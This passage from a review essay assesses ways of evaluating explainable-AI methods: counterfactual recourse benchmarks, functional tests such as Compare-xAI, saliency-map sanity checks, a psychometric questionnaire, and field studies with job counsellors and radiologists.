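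They compared nine methods. Causal recourse, the only one that used the causal model, served as a check on the metrics. It got nearly perfect output scores and satisfied every relation in two of the artificial datasets. In the third, it satisfied two out of three relations on average, because it returns a minimal set of actions rather than a complete new profile. It was too slow to run on the three larger datasets.

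The other eight varied widely, and none was consistently good. The original method of Wachter and colleagues, which looks for the smallest change and treats features as independent, scored very low on relations. Three methods search a compressed representation of the data that a neural network has learned. All three did fairly well on output, but only C-CHVAE also did reasonably well on relations. Two methods designed for tree ensembles scored high on relations and lower on output. Relation scores tended to be better with more accurate classifiers, but on the credit data the neural network had the best output score despite being the least accurate classifier.

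Relation scores are hard to compare across datasets. A variable without causes cannot break a relation, so the lowest possible score is 1/3 on the artificial datasets and 2/11 on the economic one. A bigger limitation is that the metrics require the true causal model, which a bank or hospital rarely has. Höllig also assumes that the causal model represents how users think about the world, and the benchmark involved no users.

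### Searching under constraints

Methods also differ in how they search for counterfactuals. *SAC-FACT* by Ezzeddine, Ayoub and colleagues (2023) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Its algorithm, soft actor-critic, encourages some randomness so that the program keeps trying different changes. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026), a later paper from the same group, uses the same algorithm to look for recourse that is fair to individuals and groups. According to that paper, a learned policy can offer several routes to the desired outcome, whereas solving a fixed optimisation problem for each person gives only one.

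In *Reason to explain*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2023) present REASONX, a tool that lets users add their own conditions to a counterfactual explanation, such as a fixed age or a minimum loan. It works on decision trees, where every path from root to leaf is a list of linear conditions. A constraint solver finds the nearest input that meets all the conditions and gets the other decision. In the paper's example dialogue, a refused applicant learns that paying off a car lease would help, and so would being ten years older. The applicant then asks about people aged 35 or under with the same profile, finds that the model always refuses them, and suspects age bias. The existing tool takes these questions as code, not in ordinary language.

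A run on census data shows that the nearest counterfactual can be fragile. The tree put a 19-year-old in the lower income class, and with age held fixed, the only remaining rule for the higher class required a capital gain between 5,119 and 5,316.50. Someone who gained 6,000 would fall outside that range. When the tree is a surrogate for a black box, the black box may also classify the person differently. State and colleagues had not yet evaluated REASONX formally, and they acknowledge that its advice assumes the model doesn't change over time.

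Recent evidence suggests that stating the constraints matters more than the search method. *PACE* (2026) presents a search with explicit rules about which changes are allowed, and its counterfactuals were perfectly plausible by that standard. But when the researchers restricted every method to the same allowed changes, all the methods produced equally plausible counterfactuals, and random search flipped the model's output as often as PACE did, with changes as small. PACE's search became useful when the number of allowed changes grew.

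### Better or worse: the Alien Zoo experiment

Even a feasible counterfactual can point in an unhelpful direction. An upward counterfactual describes a change that would have led to a better result, and a downward one a change that would have led to a worse result. Psychologists generally agree that upward comparisons help people prepare for next time. Downward ones can bring relief, which may make people complacent, but they can also act as a warning. Celar and Byrne had found some support for the warning effect, since people's own decisions matched a model's better after downward explanations.

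Kuhl and colleagues compared upward and downward counterfactuals in an online game called Alien Zoo. They recruited 161 people in April 2023. Each player started with 20 aliens and made 12 feeding decisions, choosing up to six of each of five plants. After each decision, a decision tree predicted how much the pack would grow or shrink, up to a limit of ten aliens. The hidden rule was that more of plant 2 helped, up to five, but only alongside one or two of plant 4. After every second decision, players saw their last two choices. One group also saw upward counterfactuals for those choices, another saw downward ones, a third saw one of each, and a control group got no explanation. The three best players in each group won a one-pound bonus.

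The upward group did best. The table shows when its lead over each of the other groups became statistically significant, and gives the results of a survey after the game. The knowledge score is the number of correct judgments, out of ten, about which plants mattered.

| Feedback | Players analysed | Upward group ahead from decision | Knowledge (of 10) | Players' rating of the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
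| Upward | 39 | – | 6.6 | 0.756 |
| Mixed | 41 | 8 | 6.0 | 0.754 |
| Downward | 38 | 7 | 5.2 | 0.705 |
| None | 40 | 4 | 6.7 | 0.760 |

The mixed group beat the control group over the last five decisions and the downward group over the last two. Downward counterfactuals alone had no detectable advantage over giving no explanation. Kuhl and colleagues attribute the pattern to regulatory fit, the match between an explanation and a person's goal, since players wanted to improve and upward counterfactuals showed them how.

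A simpler possibility is that players did well by copying the slightly better meal shown in each upward counterfactual, without understanding the rule. The mixed group got half as many of these hints, and its results fell in between. The knowledge scores are inconclusive. The upward group knew significantly more than the downward group, but no more than the control group, which received no explanations. The control group's score is probably too high, though, because many of its members answered "I do not know" and the analysis left those answers out.

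In the survey, the four groups of players did not differ significantly in how clear, understandable and usable they found the explanations. A designer who relied on those ratings would have missed the large effect on performance.

The alien-feeding game also differs from a loan application. Kuhl and colleagues chose an invented world so that nobody could use prior knowledge, which makes the comparison clean but doesn't show what happens when people have beliefs of their own. Bad choices had little consequence for the players, perhaps too little for a downward counterfactual to work as a warning. Pack size also carries over from one decision to the next, so a lucky discovery early on affects many later results. Players could try any diet immediately, whereas a loan applicant may need months to make a single change.

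### Whether standard metrics predict people's ratings

Developers mostly judge counterfactuals by metrics that a program can compute, such as how few features change. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) warned that no direct evidence linked people's sense of plausibility to the kinds of features a counterfactual changes. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) tested seven such metrics by having 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals about edible mushrooms, obesity and heart disease on qualities such as plausibility and satisfaction. About 24 people rated each counterfactual.

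Only one metric correlated significantly with overall quality across the three datasets, with a correlation of 0.31. It measures how much closer a counterfactual is to training examples of its new class than to those of any other class. The other correlations were below 0.1 in size, partly because preferences differed between datasets. For mushrooms, people preferred fewer and smaller changes. For obesity, they preferred counterfactuals that changed more of the features the model relied on. For heart disease, no metric was significantly related to the ratings. Combining metrics helped little. In the heart disease data, the best of 127 combinations explained a third of the variation in satisfaction, and using more than three or four metrics made predictions worse.

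With 25 or 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships, so weaker ones may exist. It is still good evidence against using these metrics instead of asking people. It is weaker evidence on whether the metrics predict usefulness, because the Alien Zoo players' ratings did not reflect how much the explanations had helped them. In an earlier experiment by Kuhl and colleagues, which Liedeker and colleagues cite, people learned better from the closest counterfactuals than from ones that a program had restricted to plausible data.

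## Testing explanations on models and with people

Computed metrics, people's ratings and people's performance can disagree about which of two explanations is better. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, argue that the right test depends on what the explanation is for. Both had worked on Molnar and colleagues' paper about feature importance, and they wrote this one out of frustration with what they kept seeing at XAI events. They list eight misconceptions:

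- Explanation methods need no purpose.
- One method, with the right settings, is best for everything.
- Benchmarks work without a ground truth, meaning a known correct answer.
- Explanations should match what people find intuitive.
- Neural networks trained on ordinary tasks end up with human concepts.
- Every XAI paper needs a study with people.
- A method is wrong if someone can trick it.
- Probing a model on inputs unlike its training data is harmless.

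Freiesleben and König consider the lack of purpose the most important problem. They describe a typical paper that mentions a goal such as trust, presents some theorems and attractive pictures, and ends with a win on a benchmark that its authors invented. It doesn't show that the output helps anyone do anything. Since the field has no accepted definition of explainability, they think that only a practical purpose can connect a method to the real world, and that researchers should drop a method if they can't think of anyone it would help.

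The purposes of counterfactuals also conflict. A counterfactual meant for recourse should leave out age, because people can't change their age. But one meant for contesting a decision may need to include it, as with the REASONX applicant who came to suspect age bias.

Freiesleben and König argue that explanations can't be benchmarked like ordinary machine learning predictions, because there are no known labels to compare them with. Researchers could instead evaluate explanations qualitatively, or derive a correct answer from the explanation's purpose. For example, they can test a method for learning about the data-generating process on simulated data whose process is known. But many researchers define a property they like, optimise their own method for it, and then score methods designed for other purposes on the same property. Freiesleben and König compare such benchmarks to advertising.

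One paper separates the question of what counts as an explanation from the question of which explanations are good for a particular person, and argues that only the second needs an experiment with people. Experimenters still need some theory of what counts as an explanation to choose what to test, because the number of possible "explanations" is unlimited. People may also prefer a justification, which gives good reasons for a decision, to an explanation, which gives the actual reasons.

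### Functional tests

In *Compare-xAI*, Belaid, Bornemann and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark from functional tests. In software engineering, a functional test checks whether a whole program does what a user requires, without examining its internal workings. Here each test consists of a dataset, a model and a pattern that a correct explanation should show. The explanation method gets a score between 0 and 1.

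One test uses a model that outputs 80 for a patient with both cough and fever, and 0 for everyone else. The two symptoms play identical roles, so an explanation should give them equal scores. If each symptom independently affects half the patients, the average output is 20. Knowing that a patient has one symptom raises it to 40, and knowing about both raises it to 80. Whichever symptom comes first therefore adds 20, and the other adds 40. Averaging over the two orders gives each symptom a Shapley value of 30, so the Shapley method passes. A method that follows a decision tree and credits each symptom with the change at its own split would fail, because it would give 20 to one symptom and 40 to the other.

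A variant adds 10 to the output for cough, so cough should now score higher than fever. The average output becomes 25. If the tree splits on cough first, the output goes from 25 to 50 and then to 90, so the tree-following method gives cough 25 and fever 40. Shapley values give cough 35 and fever 30.

The published benchmark has 11 tests and covers 13 methods. An earlier version, described in an October 2022 preprint by Belaid, Hüllermeier and colleagues, had 22 tests and more than 16 methods. The table below shows some of the preprint's sample scores, in percent. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the black box around one input, and MAPLE combines local linear models with tree ensembles. The last column is a recalculation.

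| Method | Fidelity | Fragility | Stability | Simplicity | Stress | Overall | Overall, zeros included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 100 | 11.1 | 85.6 | 100 | 100 | 79.3 | 79.3 |
| Permutation | 100 | 11.1 | 84.3 | 100 | 100 | 79.1 | 79.1 |
| LIME | 89.0 | 0 | 99.7 | 98.5 | 40.9 | 82.0 | 65.6 |
| SAGE | 66.7 | 11.1 | 96.9 | 100 | 55.7 | 66.1 | 66.1 |
| MAPLE | 60.0 | 11.1 | 100 | 0 | 25.5 | 49.2 | 39.3 |
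| Random scores | 12.9 | 50.0 | 30.7 | 0 | 33.3 | 31.7 | 25.4 |

No method passed every test. LIME has the highest overall score in the preprint, but only because the average leaves out any category where a method scored zero. With its zero included, LIME falls behind KernelSHAP, permutation and SAGE.

The fragility results are the most worrying. They come from an attack on explanations of a model for criminal defendants in Florida. The model is racially biased on real records but fair on any other input. Explanation methods that test it with artificial records mostly pick up its fair behavior, so race looks unimportant. A method scores 100% if it still ranks race as the most important feature, and less the lower it ranks race. Random importance scores got 50%, while no real method with a fragility score got more than 11.1%.

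Freiesleben and König would say that such attacks don't prove a method wrong, because every simple explanation leaves something out and nobody can fool all methods at once. That is fair in general, but an auditor looking for racial bias has a definite purpose, and by Freiesleben and König's own standard these methods fail to serve it.

Belaid and colleagues wanted to exclude any test whose correct answer is debatable, but the answer to one of the published tests is. In that test, two features are perfectly correlated, and a method gets full marks only if it gives one of them a score of zero. An auditor may want both to have nonzero scores, as with gender and a feature that stands in for it. The overall score is also called "comprehensibility", on the reasoning that each failed test means extra work for the user, but nobody measured how much work users did or what they understood.

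*XAI-Units* (2025) continues this approach with handcrafted models. This removes one source of doubt, since a trained model may not have learned exactly the rule the tester had in mind. The paper does not definitively rank methods, and it notes that the field still has no consensus on how to evaluate feature attributions.

### Randomising the model

An explanation of a model should depend on the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this requirement into a test for saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the pixels that affected an image model's output. The tester erases what the model has learned by replacing its trained weights with random numbers, then computes the map again. If the map looks the same, it didn't depend on that learning. A companion test compares the map with one from a model trained on shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues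 found that some existing methods depended on neither the model nor the labels, and compared them to edge detectors, which outline the shapes in a picture without a trained model.

Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, applied both tests to models that draw a box around each object in a picture and name it. They combined three detectors with four saliency methods, which were guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and a smoothed version of each. Guided backpropagation traces the output back to the pixels while suppressing negative contributions. Integrated gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each pixel along a path from a baseline image, such as a blank one, to the real image.

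For 15 images, the researchers randomised the weights in steps, starting from the last layers. They then judged the maps by eye on six criteria, such as whether the texture had changed and whether the map still traced edges. Each criterion counted as plus or minus one, and a map that did well on at least one got a bonus point, for a maximum score of 7.

| Detector | Guided backpropagation, plain and smoothed | Integrated gradients, plain and smoothed |
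|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues give two different accounts of which methods passed their tests. In their results section, all four methods pass the weight test on all detectors, because every map changed in some way. This is a very low bar, since one good point out of six is enough to pass. In their conclusion, only EfficientDet-D0 has explanations that pass both tests. That claim goes beyond their data, because they ran the label test only on a version of SSD trained to find marine debris, and all the methods they tried passed there.

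The scores do support the view that guided backpropagation is a poor choice for Faster R-CNN. Its maps had a checkerboard pattern that persisted when the weights were random. The researchers also conclude that the detector matters more than the method. This may be partly because EfficientDet-D0 lacks the components that guided backpropagation modifies, so on that detector the method works much like an ordinary gradient.

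A failed test can also be misleading. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld argue that the tasks may have caused some of the original failures. If a picture contains little besides one object, a trained model and a random one may both produce maps of that object. According to Padmanabhan and colleagues, guided backpropagation passed when Yona and Greenfeld used images that combined several objects or parts of objects.

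Researchers still use the weight test. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024), for instance, applies it to a new method. The test is most useful for ruling methods out, because even a map of pure noise would pass if it changed whenever any weight did.

### Measuring opinions with a questionnaire

None of these tests involves the people who receive explanations. *Development of a Human-Centred Psychometric Test for the Evaluation of Explanations* (Vilone and Longo, 2023) presents a questionnaire meant to collect those people's opinions reliably. Psychologists measure traits such as introversion with sets of questions, because no single question captures the whole trait, and Vilone and Longo treated explainability the same way. They piloted a first version, revised it, and examined the answers in three ways.

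Exploratory factor analysis looks for groups of questions that people tend to answer alike. Each group may correspond to one facet of explainability. For reliability they used Cronbach's alpha,

$$\alpha=\frac{k}{k-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_T^2}\right)$$

where $k$ is the number of questions, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the answers to question $i$, and $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of people's total scores. If the questions have nothing to do with each other, the variances simply add up and alpha is zero. If everyone gives the same answer to every question but people differ from one another, alpha is one. Length helps as well: with an average correlation of 0.3 between equally variable questions, five questions give an alpha of 0.68 and twenty give 0.90. A high alpha therefore doesn't prove that a questionnaire measures a single thing, which is one reason to do the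 factor analysis too.

Finally, they checked construct validity, meaning whether the questionnaire measures what it is supposed to, by comparing the answers with computed metrics. They concluded that the questionnaire was valid and reliable. The reliability claim is easier to accept than the validity claim, because metrics predicted ratings poorly in Liedeker and colleagues' later study, which makes agreement with metrics a doubtful standard for a questionnaire. Measuring opinions is also of limited use, since the Alien Zoo ratings did not track performance.

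Later work has aimed at narrower concepts. *The feature understandability scale for human-centred explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) presents two scales for measuring how well people understand features, one with eight questions for numerical features and one with nine for categorical features. This matters for attribution because a score for "debt ratio" is little use to someone who doesn't know what the term means.

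### Effects on professional decisions

*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, a Lisbon paper that Wan, Belo and colleagues posted online in 2024, describes an experiment that measured decisions directly in a European public employment service from October 2019 to June 2020. Counsellors there have to judge whether a newly registered person is likely to be unemployed for a year or more. A model gave them a risk score and a rating of low, medium or high, which they could keep or replace.

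The researchers randomly assigned six job centres to two groups. In three centres, 79 counsellors also saw six features chosen by SHAP. A high rating came with the six features that raised the risk most, a low rating with the six that lowered it most, and a medium rating with three of each. The 77 counsellors in the other centres saw no explanation. In December 2021, the researchers collected data on who had stayed unemployed.

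Wan and colleagues hypothesised that when a counsellor's beliefs conflict with the model's explanation, the counsellor may focus on the disagreement and neglect everything else about the case. For example, a counsellor may think that people who have registered many times before are good at finding new jobs, while the display lists earlier registrations as a reason for high risk. To work out how counsellors would think the model made its predictions, the researchers fitted a simple regression to those predictions, which picked out nine features, including age and length of unemployment.

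Counsellors made worse decisions when the explanation showed a feature they held a conflicting belief about. The evidence is valuable because professionals were deciding real cases and the researchers could check the outcomes. The main weakness is that the researchers randomised centres rather than counsellors, with only three centres per group, so local differences in management or the job market could look like effects of the explanations. The result concerns cases with a conflict, so it doesn't show that SHAP harms decisions in general.

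*Color Shadows 2* (Natali, Famiglini and colleagues, 2023) reports a more favourable result, in which XAI support clearly improved radiologists' diagnosis of spinal fractures from X-rays. The explanations were activation maps, which are heatmaps of the areas that influenced the model's output. The researchers also looked for automation bias, where people follow wrong advice from a machine, and for the opposite tendency to reject good advice. They warn of a "white box paradox". *Explanations considered harmful* (Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, 2024) describes this paradox as undue reliance on AI, where a persuasive explanation can make people trust wrong advice.

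Natali and colleagues did not distinguish between kinds of map and left that comparison to another paper, probably *Evidence-based XAI* by Famiglini, Campagner and colleagues (2024), which comes from the same group and concerns the same task. In that paper, eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists each diagnosed 18 X-rays using the model's advice and a map. Half the maps came from the network's last convolutional layer, as is usual, and half from the layer before it, which gives finer detail. One group of clinicians saw the traditional red and blue colours, while the other saw a scheme in which red meant a fracture and blue meant none.

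Accuracy was 4.1 percentage points higher with the finer maps, and 13.4 points higher when the model had predicted a fracture. It was 4.9 points higher with the traditional colours than with the new scheme. The researchers resampled the results of 16 clinicians to create samples of 100, which makes the differences seem more reliable than results from 16 people can justify. The 4.1-point estimate also lies outside its own 95% interval of 4.5 to 5.9. Every clinician had a map, so the study compares designs but can't show whether a map is better than none.

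AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a study that compared AI advice with and without heatmaps and included manipulated cases. Heatmaps were associated with 44% lower odds of automation bias. Among the least experienced readers, the rate of biased decisions fell from 41.7% to 20.0% with heatmaps. Across all readers, about one in five manipulated cases still led to a biased decision when a heatmap was available.

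One likely reason explanations helped radiologists but hurt some counsellors is that a radiologist can check a heatmap against the image. If the map highlights a vertebra, the radiologist can look for a fracture there. A counsellor who reads that earlier registrations raise someone's risk has nothing comparable to look at, and can only weigh that claim against personal experience.

### When to involve people

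The case for user studies is strongest where experts' hunches turn out to be wrong. Clinicians did worse with activation maps whose colours showed the model's predicted diagnosis than with maps in the traditional colours. A physician had suggested that the traditional colours might not be the best choice because they don't show the prediction. Researchers also usually take maps from the last layer because they expect it to be the most meaningful to people, and analysing the network could not have tested this expectation or the physician's suggestion.

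Freiesleben and König's objection still applies, because a user study can't establish that an explanation is faithful to the model. An edge detector might help a radiologist notice a crack in a bone, so it could look like an excellent explanation in an experiment even though it contains no information about the model. They don't oppose user studies as such. They want debugging tools tested with developers, and for recourse they accept either experiments or carefully argued criteria.

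The bank that refuses a loan needs different tests to check different aspects of its explanation. Randomising the weights can expose an explanation that doesn't depend on the model, and a functional test can show whether a method finds the right feature when the tester knows which one it is. ShapGAP can detect a surrogate that uses the features differently from the model, and the semantic meaningfulness metrics can catch advice that doesn't account for known causes. The bank needs a questionnaire to learn whether applicants find the letter clear, and an experiment to learn whether they get the loan next time. It makes sense to run the tests on the model first, so that people don't spend time on explanations that don't reflect how it works.

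Famiglini and colleagues instead propose a single ladder of evidence with ten levels, from expert opinion at the bottom to combined analyses of several experiments with real practitioners at the top. Their own study is around the middle, and the job-centre experiment would be near the top. The ladder is a reasonable way to rank evidence about whether a design helps its users, but it would be misleading for evidence about faithfulness, because even a perfect trial at the top could favour the edge detector.

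In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2024), a manifesto of 28 open problems, Longo, Brcic and 17 colleagues wrote that the field had not agreed on the meaning of many of its terms, and cited earlier work that found too few empirical studies of whether explanations are effective. They also pointed out that readers must do much of the interpreting even when a heatmap is correct. If a map highlights the teeth of a 20-year-old whom a model classifies as a young adult, the model may be responding to white teeth or to a smile. Heatmaps of time series and biological sequences are even harder to interpret.

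Some researchers now doubt that better tests and tools will be enough. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) attributes the field's problems to conceptual confusions and false assumptions, and calls for a change of paradigm. The symptoms it lists include a gap between explanation and trust, and a backfire effect. The job-centre experiment fits that diagnosis. The radiology results are harder to reconcile with it, because the readers who were most easily misled made far fewer biased decisions when shown a conventional heatmap.
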